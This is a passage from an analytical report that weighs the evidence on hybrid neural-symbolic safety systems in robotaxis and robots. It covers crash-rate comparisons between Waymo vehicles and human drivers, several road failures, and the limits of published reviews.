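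Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told the news site Axios that "pure end-to-end systems", which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) gives no figures for this claim, so it cannot serve as an ablation. The article also notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour the company's own head start.

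The chipmaker NVIDIA sells carmakers a platform with two driving systems side by side. One runs Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model, and NVIDIA describes the other as a safety-certified system for perception and planning. A diagram in a product brief (NVIDIA, 2025) shows a validated plan from the foundation model and a fallback plan. This arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, although the brief does not explain what triggers the fallback. The platform's guardrails, which include automatic emergency braking, fit the definition of a symbolic method better than Waymo's layer does, because NVIDIA describes them as deterministic, rule-based functions.

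The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this platform. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* reports that the car achieved the highest overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's vehicle safety assessor. But that score also covers how well the car protects people in a crash, and Euro NCAP did not test the car with one of its two driving systems removed. The CLA's system also needs a human driver's supervision, so the car has no driverless record to compare with Waymo's.

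### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Three comparisons cover Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo publishes the first, and its latest version runs to June 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the second, made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the third, a comparison of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re made with Waymo.

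| Comparison | Driverless miles | What it counts | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious or fatal injuries | 95% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes in which any airbag opened | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer |
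| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Claims for property damage | 88% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Claims for bodily injury | 92% fewer |

Only the IIHS comparison comes from outside Waymo, and it uses mileage that Waymo supplied. The law requires operators to report crashes but not miles, and other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

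Teoh and colleagues had to make crash reports for robotaxis and human drivers comparable, because robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. They read descriptions of 736 robotaxi crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police for 22% of them. By this measure, Waymo's driverless vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

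The result varied widely by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where Waymo's cars had driven few miles. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer crashes with injuries. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and years and use different human benchmarks. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Dense districts tend to have more crashes, so the wider average may make Waymo's vehicles look worse.

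Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also omit recent crashes if Waymo had not yet obtained the police reports.

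Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because they have no occupants to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raised the 28% to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Empty cars should affect Waymo's airbag figure much less, because it includes airbags in any vehicle, and that figure also shows an 82% reduction.

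Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Swiss Re and Waymo addressed the age of the car by comparing Waymo's claims with those for the latest models driven by humans. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. Waymo has not compared its crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

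Waymo's record also covers a limited range of conditions. Its cities have little snow, and its human benchmark excludes motorways. Analysts caution that the vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Like the driving experiments, this record therefore provides little evidence about driving in unfamiliar snow.

### Why the whole system gets the credit

The pattern of crashes does not show which component is responsible. Waymo's vehicles ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A strict rule about following distance could have this effect, but so could a neural network that is never distracted or a lidar that measures distance accurately.

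Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so the analysis could include operators that do not publish their mileage. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes were counted. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. A language model sorted the written crash reports into types, and its choices agreed with the structured records 74% of the time. Jang's checks suggest that classification errors do not explain the single-vehicle result, but the result for turning vehicles is less secure. Neither result shows which part of the vehicle prevented the crashes.

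Waymo also describes a shift over the years from many small models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, to a few large ones. The company's posts do not date the introduction of the validation layer, so it is unclear how many of the 271.3 million miles the vehicles drove with it. The record supports the claim that these vehicles, on these streets, have crashed much less often than human drivers, but it does not show whether the validation layer prevents many crashes or hardly any.

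A company could get more informative data by logging every path the layer rejected, simulating what would have happened without the intervention, and counting the collisions. The simulation would have errors, but the result would at least estimate the effect of the layer alone.

Outsiders also have trouble interpreting the public crash database. For a car with no driver on board, Waymo enters "none" as the operator type, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered "remote". When Jang selected only "none", 455 of the 456 crashes were Waymo's. Towing records are also misleading, because companies collect robotaxis that can no longer drive themselves, however slight the damage. The robotaxi alone was towed in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in only 159, although the robotaxi was usually the one standing still.

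### Three failures on the road

Crash rates miss many failures. In 2025, Waymo vehicles in Atlanta and Austin illegally passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and Waymo issued a software recall that December. Passing a bus without hitting anything does not count as a crash, so these violations do not affect the figures in the table.

The school-bus rule was well known and easy to write down, so the failures cannot be blamed on an obscure law. But the case is weak evidence for or against rule checkers. The software recall alone does not establish whether a car failed to detect the bus's signals, misjudged when it could proceed, or went wrong in some other way, and Waymo's posts do not make clear whether the validation layer checked the school-bus rule at the time.

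The second failure happened in San Francisco later that December, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone must stop and take turns. But according to the company, a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it goes. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed, and some cars stood still and added to the congestion.

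Suppose, using invented numbers, that the staff can answer 30 requests a minute and normally receive ten. If the power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait another ten minutes. The problem came from many cars needing help at once. Each was following a cautious procedure that would work well for one car alone, so a test with one car at one dark junction would probably have gone smoothly. Calling an operator is also a common fallback when a shield blocks every action, so designers of hybrid systems need to plan for the same kind of overload.

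In an earlier accident, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the person across a San Francisco street. According to Yang and colleagues, the perception software misclassified the situation and the planner began to pull over instead of keeping the car still. Pulling over is a sensible response to many problems, but not when a person is under the car. Teoh and colleagues name this as one of two crashes that damaged public confidence enough to shut down driverless programmes. Whether a fleet stays on the road therefore depends on more than a low average crash rate.

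### Robots and industrial plants

No comparable public record seems to exist for service robots or industrial plants that use neurosymbolic systems. Yang and colleagues mention a Unitree H1 humanoid robot that lost control and damaged equipment during testing in July 2025. They also cite a lawsuit by a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI, who alleged that its robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Neither case can be turned into a rate without the number of robots and their hours of work.

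Companies describe hybrid systems for these settings. In AI Magazine (2026), a Hitachi executive says his team uses formal logic as a "safety harness" around generative models' decisions, which must pass validation before they are carried out. Another executive recommends symbolic constraints that prevent unsafe actions and keep equipment within its operating limits. Neither gives figures for blocked actions, accidents or unnecessary stoppages.

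*Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* (James, 2026) reports that Nvidia introduced a safety system for robots in July 2026 and that the humanoid robot maker Agility was the first to adopt it. The launch is evidence of commercial interest, but it is not yet evidence that the system reduces injuries.

### What reviews of neurosymbolic AI cover

Because there are so few operating records, readers may turn to reviews to find out how well neurosymbolic systems work in general. Whether a review can show this depends on how the reviewers chose their papers. A systematic review should state where the reviewers searched, which papers they excluded and why, so that others can repeat the selection. It can then give meaningful proportions, such as the share of systems that researchers tested on changed data.

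Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cognitive AI Systems*, call their survey systematic but do not describe how they selected papers. They sort 14 methods into five groups by how the neural and symbolic parts fit together. Examples include a program that plays Go and others that solve visual puzzles, answer questions about pictures or do mathematics. They don't count how many systems were tested for robustness, had public code or were used outside a laboratory, but they conclude that applications were still limited to "basic decision-making and reasoning problems". The survey comes from a 2023 workshop, so it predates most of the vehicle and robot experiments with foundation models.

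Wan and colleagues' most useful evidence for physical systems concerns speed. They timed each part of three neurosymbolic programs on an ordinary processor and graphics card. The symbolic part accounted for 45%, 52% and 92% of the running time. The slowest program, which solves visual puzzles, took five times as long when the task grew from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3. Much of the symbolic work had to wait for the neural network's output, so the two parts could not simply run at the same time. The programs were not designed for vehicles, and modern hardware is faster, but the measurements are evidence against assuming that a symbolic part adds little running time.

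Even a review with a clear selection method can only include what researchers publish. Suppose 40 teams each add a rule program that makes no real difference. By chance, about 20 measure a small improvement and 20 a small loss. If only the first 20 write up their results, a reviewer will find 20 papers that all report a benefit. Selecting papers partly for demonstrated effectiveness, as Hakim and colleagues did in their cybersecurity survey, makes the problem worse.

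Robotaxi companies in the United States have to report their crashes, but researchers don't have to report a hybrid that did worse than the network alone. The number of such hybrids is therefore unknown.
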